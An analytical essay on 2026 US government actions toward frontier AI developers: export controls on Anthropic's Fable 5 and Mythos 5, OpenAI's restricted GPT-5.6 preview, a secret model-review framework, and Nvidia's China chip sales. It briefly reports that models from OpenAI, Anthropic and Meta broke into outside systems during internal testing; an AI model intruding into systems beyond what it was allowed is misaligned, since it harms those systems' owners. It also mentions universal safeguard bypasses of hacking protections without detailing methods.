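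Anthropic also promised government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It said it would notify officials quickly about serious bypasses, set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of these commitments extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

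Lutnick mostly credited the promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm that represented Legion, reports that his letter of 30 June listed three commitments: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. DW gives the same list from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. The list does not mention the new classifier, though the classifier could count as addressing a risk. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

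Spencer Fane's lawyers also noticed that Lutnick addressed the letter to Brown instead of Amodei. They took this as a sign that the two sides had kept Amodei out of the negotiations because the administration disliked him. Lutnick may simply have written to Brown because Brown had been on the calls with him since the first weekend.

The sequence resembles rent extraction, since officials eased the restriction once Anthropic had made concessions. But most of the concessions concern security, unlike a campaign donation or a promise to build a factory. Telling officials about bypasses addresses the danger they had cited, while providing computing power for government research and giving the government a say in future releases are less directly related to it. The government first demanded that Anthropic fix one bypass or withdraw two models, and it ended up with a continuing role in the company's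 releases. Anthropic may have been glad to agree, since it had long argued that government should be able to block unsafe models. However, the result was a private agreement with the commerce secretary rather than the transparent process, set out in law and applied to every developer, that Anthropic had asked for.

The government has not published the detailed terms of that agreement. Lutnick wrote that his department could impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define either condition, and he did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the dispute with Anthropic, told The Information that export controls could rein in AI laboratories (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

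## Whether other AI developers were treated the same way

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, it said in a statement that philipreal quoted on the forum LessWrong that it had checked the reported bypass and found the same level of capability in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Officials did not restrict GPT-5.5. If the two models were alike, the government treated similar companies differently.

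### GPT-5.5 and the level of Mythos

Anthropic's claim has some outside support. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests and could not confirm that OpenAI's later updates fixed it. On the published evidence, this was a worse failure than Fable 5's, because Anthropic said none of its testers had found a universal bypass before launch.

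Officials replied that GPT-5.5 was a less dangerous model to begin with. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the standard set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a similar argument from David Sacks. He wrote that Fable was "Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. On this view, the same flaw in two companies' safeguards can justify different responses if one company's model is more dangerous.

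It is hard to tell from public tests whether GPT-5.5 was weaker. In the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, one extra success is almost no evidence that Mythos is stronger, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking exercises. But the institute had tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and not the later Mythos 5 model behind Fable 5.

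Later results make the officials' ranking plausible. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the company's next model as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Roytburg and Nolan wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that GPT-5.6 still appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5. If so, GPT-5.5 probably lagged further.

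This does not answer Anthropic's narrower point about how much help Amazon's researchers had actually got from Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). Officials were worried about what somebody might get out of Fable 5 later, so Stamos could be right about the bypass that Amazon found and officials could still be right to fear a worse one.

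A fair test would settle most of this. One team would attack the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, as available to customers on 12 June, for the same number of hours each. It would then use its best bypass of each model to attempt the same difficult hacking tasks, some involving unpublished flaws, with the same computing budget. If Fable 5 got much further, officials had a reason to restrict only that model. If the two got about equally far, the stated reason for singling out Anthropic fails. The NSA may already have some of these results, because officials asked it to help review Fable 5. The government could show them to a congressional committee without publishing them.

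The UK institute published its attack results at the end of April, before the White House had finished its review order, so officials in Washington had no settled procedure for responding to them. This also helps excuse their inaction in April, but it is a weaker excuse for June, when GPT-5.5 was still available and officials were treating a bypass as an emergency.

### Two models for security specialists

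On 22 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over the export order, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures how well an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic was held up.

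Mythos 5 and OpenAI's cybersecurity model are better matched than Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Neither was for the general public, and both companies had partners abroad. OpenAI had set up a consortium for its model called Daybreak, and Quartz (2026) compared this consortium to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI announced on the same day that it had expanded its partnerships with organisations in the European Union and seven countries, including South Korea. At that point Anthropic could not let any foreign national use Mythos 5 without a licence, and one of the partners that had got it into trouble was South Korean.

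This benchmark result is the best evidence that the government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in June. But it comes from only one benchmark, and a model that is good at reproducing known flaws may not be good at finding new ones. Officials may also have trusted OpenAI's choice of partners more than Anthropic's after their dispute with Anthropic over SK Telecom. The White House did not respond when Axios asked about the difference. Officials did not disclose any other measure of "Mythos level" on which GPT-5.5-Cyber fell short.

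### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Within days the government restricted OpenAI too. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its unnamed source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The official quoted on 13 June had said the government would treat any such model this way.

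OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI limited access because of the White House's request. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models, but had not originally planned to do so, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

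OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. It confirmed that the government had asked for the limit and that it had told officials which customers were taking part. The preview covered three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which officials had not restricted, but it also reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions.

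OpenAI objected publicly to making the arrangement "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a reusable process. In a memo to employees, reported by The Information, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model".

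The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released all three versions to the public two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the tests and meetings had been voluntary.

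| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool used | Export-control letter from the commerce secretary | Request from two White House offices |
| Notice given | An afternoon, three days after launch | Before launch, during talks that had begun weeks earlier |
| Legal force | Binding, with a threat of criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Length | 14 days until the partial return of Mythos 5; 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days from limited preview to public release |
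| Who could use the models meanwhile | Nobody at first; approved organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 customers whose names officials had seen |
| Conditions | New safeguard on Fable 5; commitments on security risks, future releases and reporting; Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement | Further government testing and meetings |

The legal difference was large, since OpenAI could in principle have refused, while Anthropic risked prosecution. Anthropic also had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work, while OpenAI only had to postpone one. In other ways the two companies were treated similarly. Both waited less than three weeks for a full release, sent technical staff to Washington, and had to let officials help decide who got early access. Lutnick let roughly 100 organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5, a longer list than OpenAI's.

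Officials have a reasonable explanation for giving Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. They say Anthropic had already refused a request to act, whereas OpenAI agreed to one. They also had time to ask OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market. But OpenAI agreed less than two weeks after Lutnick shut down its main rival's best models. One person familiar with the Fable episode had predicted to Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House" afterwards. OpenAI's agreement was therefore not entirely voluntary, and nobody knows what officials would have done if it had released GPT-5.6 anyway.

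The GPT-5.6 episode also weakens two simpler explanations for the June order. Officials who wanted only to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to hold back OpenAI's flagship model as well. And if donations bought protection from restrictions, OpenAI should have had it, since Altman and Brockman donated to Trump's side. Political goodwill may still have helped OpenAI get a polite request, but the evidence is not enough to distinguish its effect from those of the difference in timing and OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

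### Who chooses the early users

A security firm that gets a frontier model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws they cannot, and a software company with early access can start building products sooner. Until June, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which customers received their most capable models first.

Lutnick's approved list of 26 June openly gave the government the choice of who could use Mythos 5. The government's role in choosing customers for GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI's announcement refers only to telling officials about partners' participation. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback, while the Associated Press described the customers as approved by the administration. Feedback and approval may have the same effect in practice, because a company that wants officials' cooperation for its full release will probably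 drop any customer they object to.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the government meant to make this permanent. According to Quartz's summary of the story, a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body to decide which partners could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would need its agreement before including any partner in a launch. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presented the change as already in force and wrote that CNBC had relied on two people familiar with the matter. Quartz described the programme as still being set up, which is the safer reading because CNBC's sources were unnamed.

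A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, saying that decisions on "timing and scope" rested entirely with the companies and that any engagement with the government was voluntary. This fits the executive order but poorly describes what happened in June, when Lutnick decided by letter who could use Mythos 5 and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request. The denial also concerned releases, while CNBC's story was mainly about partners.

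If CNBC's account is right, Gold Eagle goes further than the order of 2 June, under which the government and the developer select trusted partners together. It would also give companies that merely use AI a reason to lobby officials for early access, and a developer's relations with the White House could affect its customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight behind it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

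Some of the president's allies also objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks warned in late June that the administration was departing from the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier by restricting access to the best American models. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Two weeks before, he had defended the order against Fable 5. His objection now covered a restriction on OpenAI too. Few people outside government had better access to Trump, but the release of GPT-5.6 was still limited.

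### The unpublished review framework

A general procedure could have made these decisions more consistent. The order of 2 June had given the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to write one. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies had to develop the classified tests, set the threshold for coverage and design the framework for the reviews.

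On Monday 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It did not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order keeps the threshold secret, and officials will tell developers and researchers what it is only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework itself, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* said that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

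#### Who saw it

Reports conflict on what the companies had seen. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on the morning of 4 August that those three and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports may be right if the three companies had commented on an early version but had not seen the finished one. The difference matters for judging influence because commenting on a draft gives a company a chance to change it, which attending a briefing usually does not.

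Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House later that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios referred to several staff-level meetings that day, so different companies may have attended different ones. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Before the meetings, the White House had said it was engaging with "many more" companies than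 the three leading developers.

Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Semafor reports that officials nevertheless told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

#### What it reportedly contains

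Axios' *Scoop* of early August has the fullest description, from several people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. (Customers can use a closed-source model, such as Claude or GPT-5.6, only through its developer, while anyone can download and run an open one.) The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out each review, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

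During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a review could disrupt even a company that had no plans to release the model that month, because AI developers use their unreleased models for their own work. Limiting staff access would also address a danger that most proposals for regulating AI ignore, which is that an unreleased model can do damage from inside the company that built it.

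The framework excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. One practical reason is that the review depends on keeping a model secure and giving only a few trusted users access, which is impossible when anyone can download it. A voluntary American process also could not compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to submit their models. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the danger officials had cited in June. If an American company released an open model as capable as Mythos, the framework would not cover it, even though the company could never withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

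Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent supporter of open models and had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before the briefing. Nvidia staff attended the briefing, where open models came up. So a company with access to the president got an outcome it favoured. But the published accounts do not describe Huang asking for the exclusion, and the practical reason may explain it just as well.

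### Whether secrecy favours large developers

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, including the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) also says that the companies that had read the rules were "the big ones".

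Secrecy could help large companies. A developer that knows roughly where the threshold lies can tell months ahead whether its next model will need a review and plan the launch around it. A developer that was never briefed may not volunteer, because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to. Customers may also come to prefer models the government has examined, as smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared. The largest companies may also have had a head start on compliance. Semafor expected the framework to mirror reviews already under way involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

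The framework could instead help companies that are trying to catch up, as Nolan points out. As described, it places its direct burdens on the leading developers and leaves everyone else free to release models without a 30-day review. Stigler expected established firms to seek rules that keep newcomers out, but a voluntary review that applies only to the most advanced models doesn't do that. OpenAI, one of the companies said to benefit, had publicly opposed making the June arrangement permanent.

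Buyers will mostly determine which effect is larger. If banks, hospitals and government agencies start to require a reviewed model, exclusion from the review becomes a barrier, and small developers won't be able to learn from any public document how to get a review. If buyers don't care, exclusion mainly saves small developers money. In either case, the secrecy would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture without some sign that the large developers had sought it, and the reported objections came partly from industry.

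The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, but others have offered security reasons. The best argument is that developers might try to "game" any benchmarks the government used, as Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios. A company that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold while leaving it dangerous in other ways. A published threshold might also show foreign governments what level of hacking ability American systems could not yet withstand, and details of where companies must store unreleased models would be useful to thieves. The coalition itself accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of the framework.

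These arguments justify secrecy only for the tests, the threshold and the storage arrangements, which is less than the White House has chosen to keep secret. The government could, without helping an attacker, publish who makes a decision, how long it may take, how officials pick trusted partners, and what a company can do if it thinks officials have made a mistake. Secrecy also does little to prevent gaming when officials may tell the threshold to the developers whose models are closest to it, since those developers have the most to gain by staying below it.

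Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, thought the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Around the start of September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

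### Later releases and how far treatment converged

Google appears to have gone through a similar process without a public fight. Forlini reports that Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. SenX AI's *May 6 Roundup* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give officials early access to their frontier models. The agreement shows that xAI was willing to take part, but not how officials handled any particular version of Grok or whether Musk's relations with the president made a difference.

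In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems three times, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. These were actual intrusions, whereas Amazon's researchers had only shown in June what an attacker might do. Neither Forlini nor Nolan reports an export order against any of the three companies in response. Officials may have reasoned that export controls on customers would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory. The reported response did not single out Anthropic, even though it disclosed more incidents than Meta.

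OpenAI had released Astra, the first of its GPT-6 models, by early September, and Gold reports that the release increased the pressure on the White House to publish its framework. Comparing the treatment of Astra, Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the newer versions of Grok would be a natural way to test whether the framework treats companies alike. Release dates alone are weak evidence, since a model may have reached the market quickly because it fell below the secret threshold, because officials finished early, or because its developer never volunteered it. To compare the four companies, an outsider would need to know which models the NSA director counted as covered, how long officials kept each one, what changes they asked for and which customers they turned away.

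US officials began treating the leading developers more alike between June and August. At the start of June, they had let Anthropic launch Fable 5 and then forced it off the market within days. By August, they were examining models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release, had helped decide who could use two companies' models early, and had presented the same framework to all of them. They did this mostly by extending restrictions to OpenAI, rather than by giving Anthropic the freedom OpenAI had in the spring.

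The companies' legal positions still differed. Only Anthropic had received a binding order, and the commerce secretary had reserved the right, in a letter to the company, to reimpose it. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon's designation. It therefore has more reason than its rivals to agree when officials ask for a delay or a change to a customer list under the voluntary framework.

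## Nvidia's access and the easing of chip export limits

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier AI companies use to train and run their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the Trump administration to let the company sell more chips to China. In 2025 the administration relaxed its limits on these sales twice, both times soon after Huang had met the president, and asked for a share of the proceeds. The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, also handled the export licences for Nvidia's chips.

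### The H20 chip

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay just within earlier US limits on exports to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company privately that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced the same requirement for its MI308. Neither company could expect to get a licence, so the requirement was effectively a ban. China had provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24% of AMD's.

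A few days earlier, Huang had met Trump on the sidelines of a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. NPR reported on 9 April that, after the dinner, the White House had dropped its plan to restrict exports of the H20. But that same day, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports would be restricted.

Huang tried again in July. Nvidia confirmed that he met Trump in Washington that month, but said they discussed jobs, manufacturing and American leadership in AI. Quartz reported that he had made the case for the H20 directly to Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Within days the administration assured Nvidia that it would get its licences. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes this as a quiet reversal, three months after the ban. Officials announced no new finding about the risk they had cited in April.

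Commerce began issuing the licences in August, reportedly on the 8th, two days after Huang met Trump at the White House. The press then reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15%. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so few were sold.

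### The H200 chip

The H200 has roughly six times the H20's processing power but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huang met Trump again on 3 December 2025, while officials were considering whether to allow the H200's sale to China. Huang told reporters that they had discussed export controls, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). He also met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee that day, Fortune (2025) reported.

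Five days later Trump announced that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and that the United States would receive 25%. He offered AMD and other American chipmakers the same terms but kept the Blackwell chips off limits.

The Commerce Department published the detailed rule in January 2026. Officials had previously refused such licences by default, but they now consider each application on its merits. The seller has to show that the exports won't leave American customers short, and shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of that chip's US sales. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

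For months, hardly any H200s reached China. By May the administration had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, according to a Reuters report cited by The National (2026), but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Much of the delay came from the Chinese side. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August, but that most of what each was licensed to buy had to stay outside mainland China. In November, with the January rule still in force, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

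### What the government's share is worth

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published chip licensing figures on 19 November. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to send more than 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 75,000 for Alibaba (Reuters, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

If Alibaba bought its full 75,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would total $2.25 billion. The government's 25% share would be $562.5 million, or $7,500 a chip. At the 15% rate agreed for the H20, its share would be $337.5 million. If all 879,000 chips sold at the assumed price, the government would receive about $6.6 billion at the 25% rate.

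It has probably received far less, because a licence only permits shipment. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. At the same assumed price, an order of that size would bring in $75 million.

The example also shows why Nvidia would accept the charge. If a chip cost $10,000 to make and deliver, the charge would reduce Nvidia's profit from $20,000 to $12,500, but without a licence it would earn nothing.

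### The ban on export taxes and licence fees

The August 2025 arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court held that this clause barred a harbour tax on exporters, because the tax, which the government had called a user fee, was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the services exporters received. A charge of 15% of revenue looks similar. Separately, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application.

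The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, and that a share of later sales is not a fee for processing an application. It could also argue that chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China are not exported from any American state. The argument about Taiwan is better than it may sound, but the argument that the companies agreed is weak, because Nvidia could not sell the chips without the government's permission.

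For the H200, the administration turned the payment into an import tariff. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips entering the United States, using a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports for national security. The new licensing rule requires chips going from Taiwan to China to stop in the United States for testing, and the government collects the duty when they enter the country.

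| | H20, August 2025 | H200, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15% of revenue from sales in China | 25% of the chips' declared value |
| Legal form | An understanding, with no published regulation | Import tariff |
| How officials decide on licences | No published criteria | Case by case under a published rule |
| Main legal weakness | Resembles an export tax and a licence fee | Taxes chips that enter the country only because the government sends them there |

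The later design is much easier to defend, since presidents have wide powers over imports and the duty is separate from the licence application. But a court that looked at the substance might still treat the duty as a charge on exports. Routing the chips through the United States also makes it harder to argue that they are not exported from an American state. The 1962 law concerns threats to national security, and it is hard to see how importing a chip for a few days of testing poses one.

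The courts may never decide these questions, because Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, would rather pay than lose their licences.

### Whether Huang changed the decisions

Huang, Nvidia and Trump have all confirmed meetings between the two men. MEXC, a less reliable source, reports that Huang met Trump privately at least six times and travelled with him to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Britain. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for the White House ballroom. She also said that Trump "apparently" still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

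Trump's account of the August bargaining is better evidence of influence than anything in the Anthropic cases, because he took part in the conversation and described on the record how it changed the terms. The only change it proves is that Huang got the government's share lowered from 20% to 15%, but it also shows that Trump was settling export policy with him personally.

The evidence on the decisions to allow the sales is more circumstantial. In July, August and December, the government eased the limits within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump. The two met often, however, which makes the timing less striking, and the April restriction came despite their dinner that month. Huang also did not get everything he wanted, since Nvidia had sought a complete exemption from the export rules, according to The National.

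Commerce's later handling of the licences also looks unusual. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. If they are right, officials overrode the normal check on a licence. But Kessler may simply have been carrying out a policy the president had already announced.

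Officials treated Nvidia and AMD alike. They restricted both companies' chips in April, released them in July, and set the same percentages for both. If Huang's lobbying caused the change, AMD benefited without needing the same access.

The government's policy was much less stable over time. In April 2025 officials considered the H20 too dangerous to sell, but eight months later they agreed to allow sales of a chip about six times as powerful. A White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, said that the administration had been "very consistent" in reserving the most advanced chips for American companies (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), which is fair as far as the Blackwell chips go.

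Huang probably influenced these decisions. The case comes closer to regulatory capture than the earlier cases, because a company openly worked for a policy change and got it. People still disagree about whether the change went against the public interest.

Trump later intervened to help Huang himself. Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a former executive of a Singapore customer. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that she has links to Chinese intelligence; Huang has said he does not believe she is a spy. Nvidia's board first rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Officials had spent the weekend planning Huang's return and giving the company assurances (CBS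 News, *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*). This shows how much Trump wanted Huang in the job, though it cannot explain decisions made a year earlier.

### Other reasons to allow the sales

Trade talks explain the July reversal about as well as Huang's meeting does. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and that summer the two governments were trying to undo some of their measures against each other. Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets. Trump also took Huang to Beijing in May 2026, and Semafor quoted a former Taiwanese legislator who thought Trump wanted Huang there as a bargaining chip.

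The talks explain the H200 decision less well. Trump announced no Chinese concession in return, and Beijing then held back its own approvals for months, which would be surprising if it had bargained for the decision.

Officials also argued that selling some chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programs written for Nvidia's chips rely on Nvidia's software, and moving them to a Chinese chip takes time and money. If American companies leave the market, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers and the revenue to improve their chips. The argument is reasonable, and people with no financial stake in Nvidia also accept it. But it depends on China letting its companies rely on American technology, and Beijing has limited purchases and promoted domestic chips. Any chips that do arrive also help Chinese developers compete with American developers.

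This explanation is also hard to separate from Huang's influence, because Huang himself argued that the sales would keep China dependent. Briefly's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* credits both him and David Sacks with persuading the administration. Huang influenced the decision by persuasion if his argument convinced Trump to allow the sales, but he had little influence, despite his access, if Sacks would have convinced Trump anyway.

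Revenue explains less of the decision to allow H20 sales than headlines suggested. The administration promised the licences in July, and the 15% revenue share became public only in August. The payment may have helped to get the licences issued, but there is no sign that it prompted the promise. Even $6.6 billion is only about 0.1% of the roughly $5 trillion the government collects each year. The share may have mattered more because Trump could cite it when critics asked what the country was getting.

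### When the payment conflicts with the security reason

A $7,500 payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger that Chinese use of an H200 would pose to the United States, and if there is no danger, the security law gives no reason to charge. Sorkin (2025) made a related point in *Nvidia Can Sell More Chips in China. Now What?* when Trump announced the decision, observing that the administration had connected national security to tax revenue.

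The two aims conflict most directly over volume, because each additional chip adds to both China's computing power and the government's receipts. An official who refuses a licence for 75,000 chips gives up half a billion dollars, at the price assumed above. The January rule limits this temptation by capping volume and requiring screening, and Commerce approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to ship. So there is no evidence that officials simply approved whatever would bring in money.

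The choice of customers raises more doubt. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received licences for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total, and all four appear on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the licences at all. Commerce replied that the rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after their licences had been approved, which makes Commerce's decisions look somewhat better.

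### Congress and the AI companies

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Anthropic and Microsoft supported it, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren has since said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won". Huang had also spoken publicly against the GAIN AI Act.

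In July 2026, lawmakers added the AI Overwatch Act to the next defence bill. The act, as first proposed by the Republican committee chairman Brian Mast, would let Congress review and block chip exports to China much as it can arms sales. By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions (Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

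Huang's affair then made it politically risky to defend the sales. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang defended selling older chips where the government permits it. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

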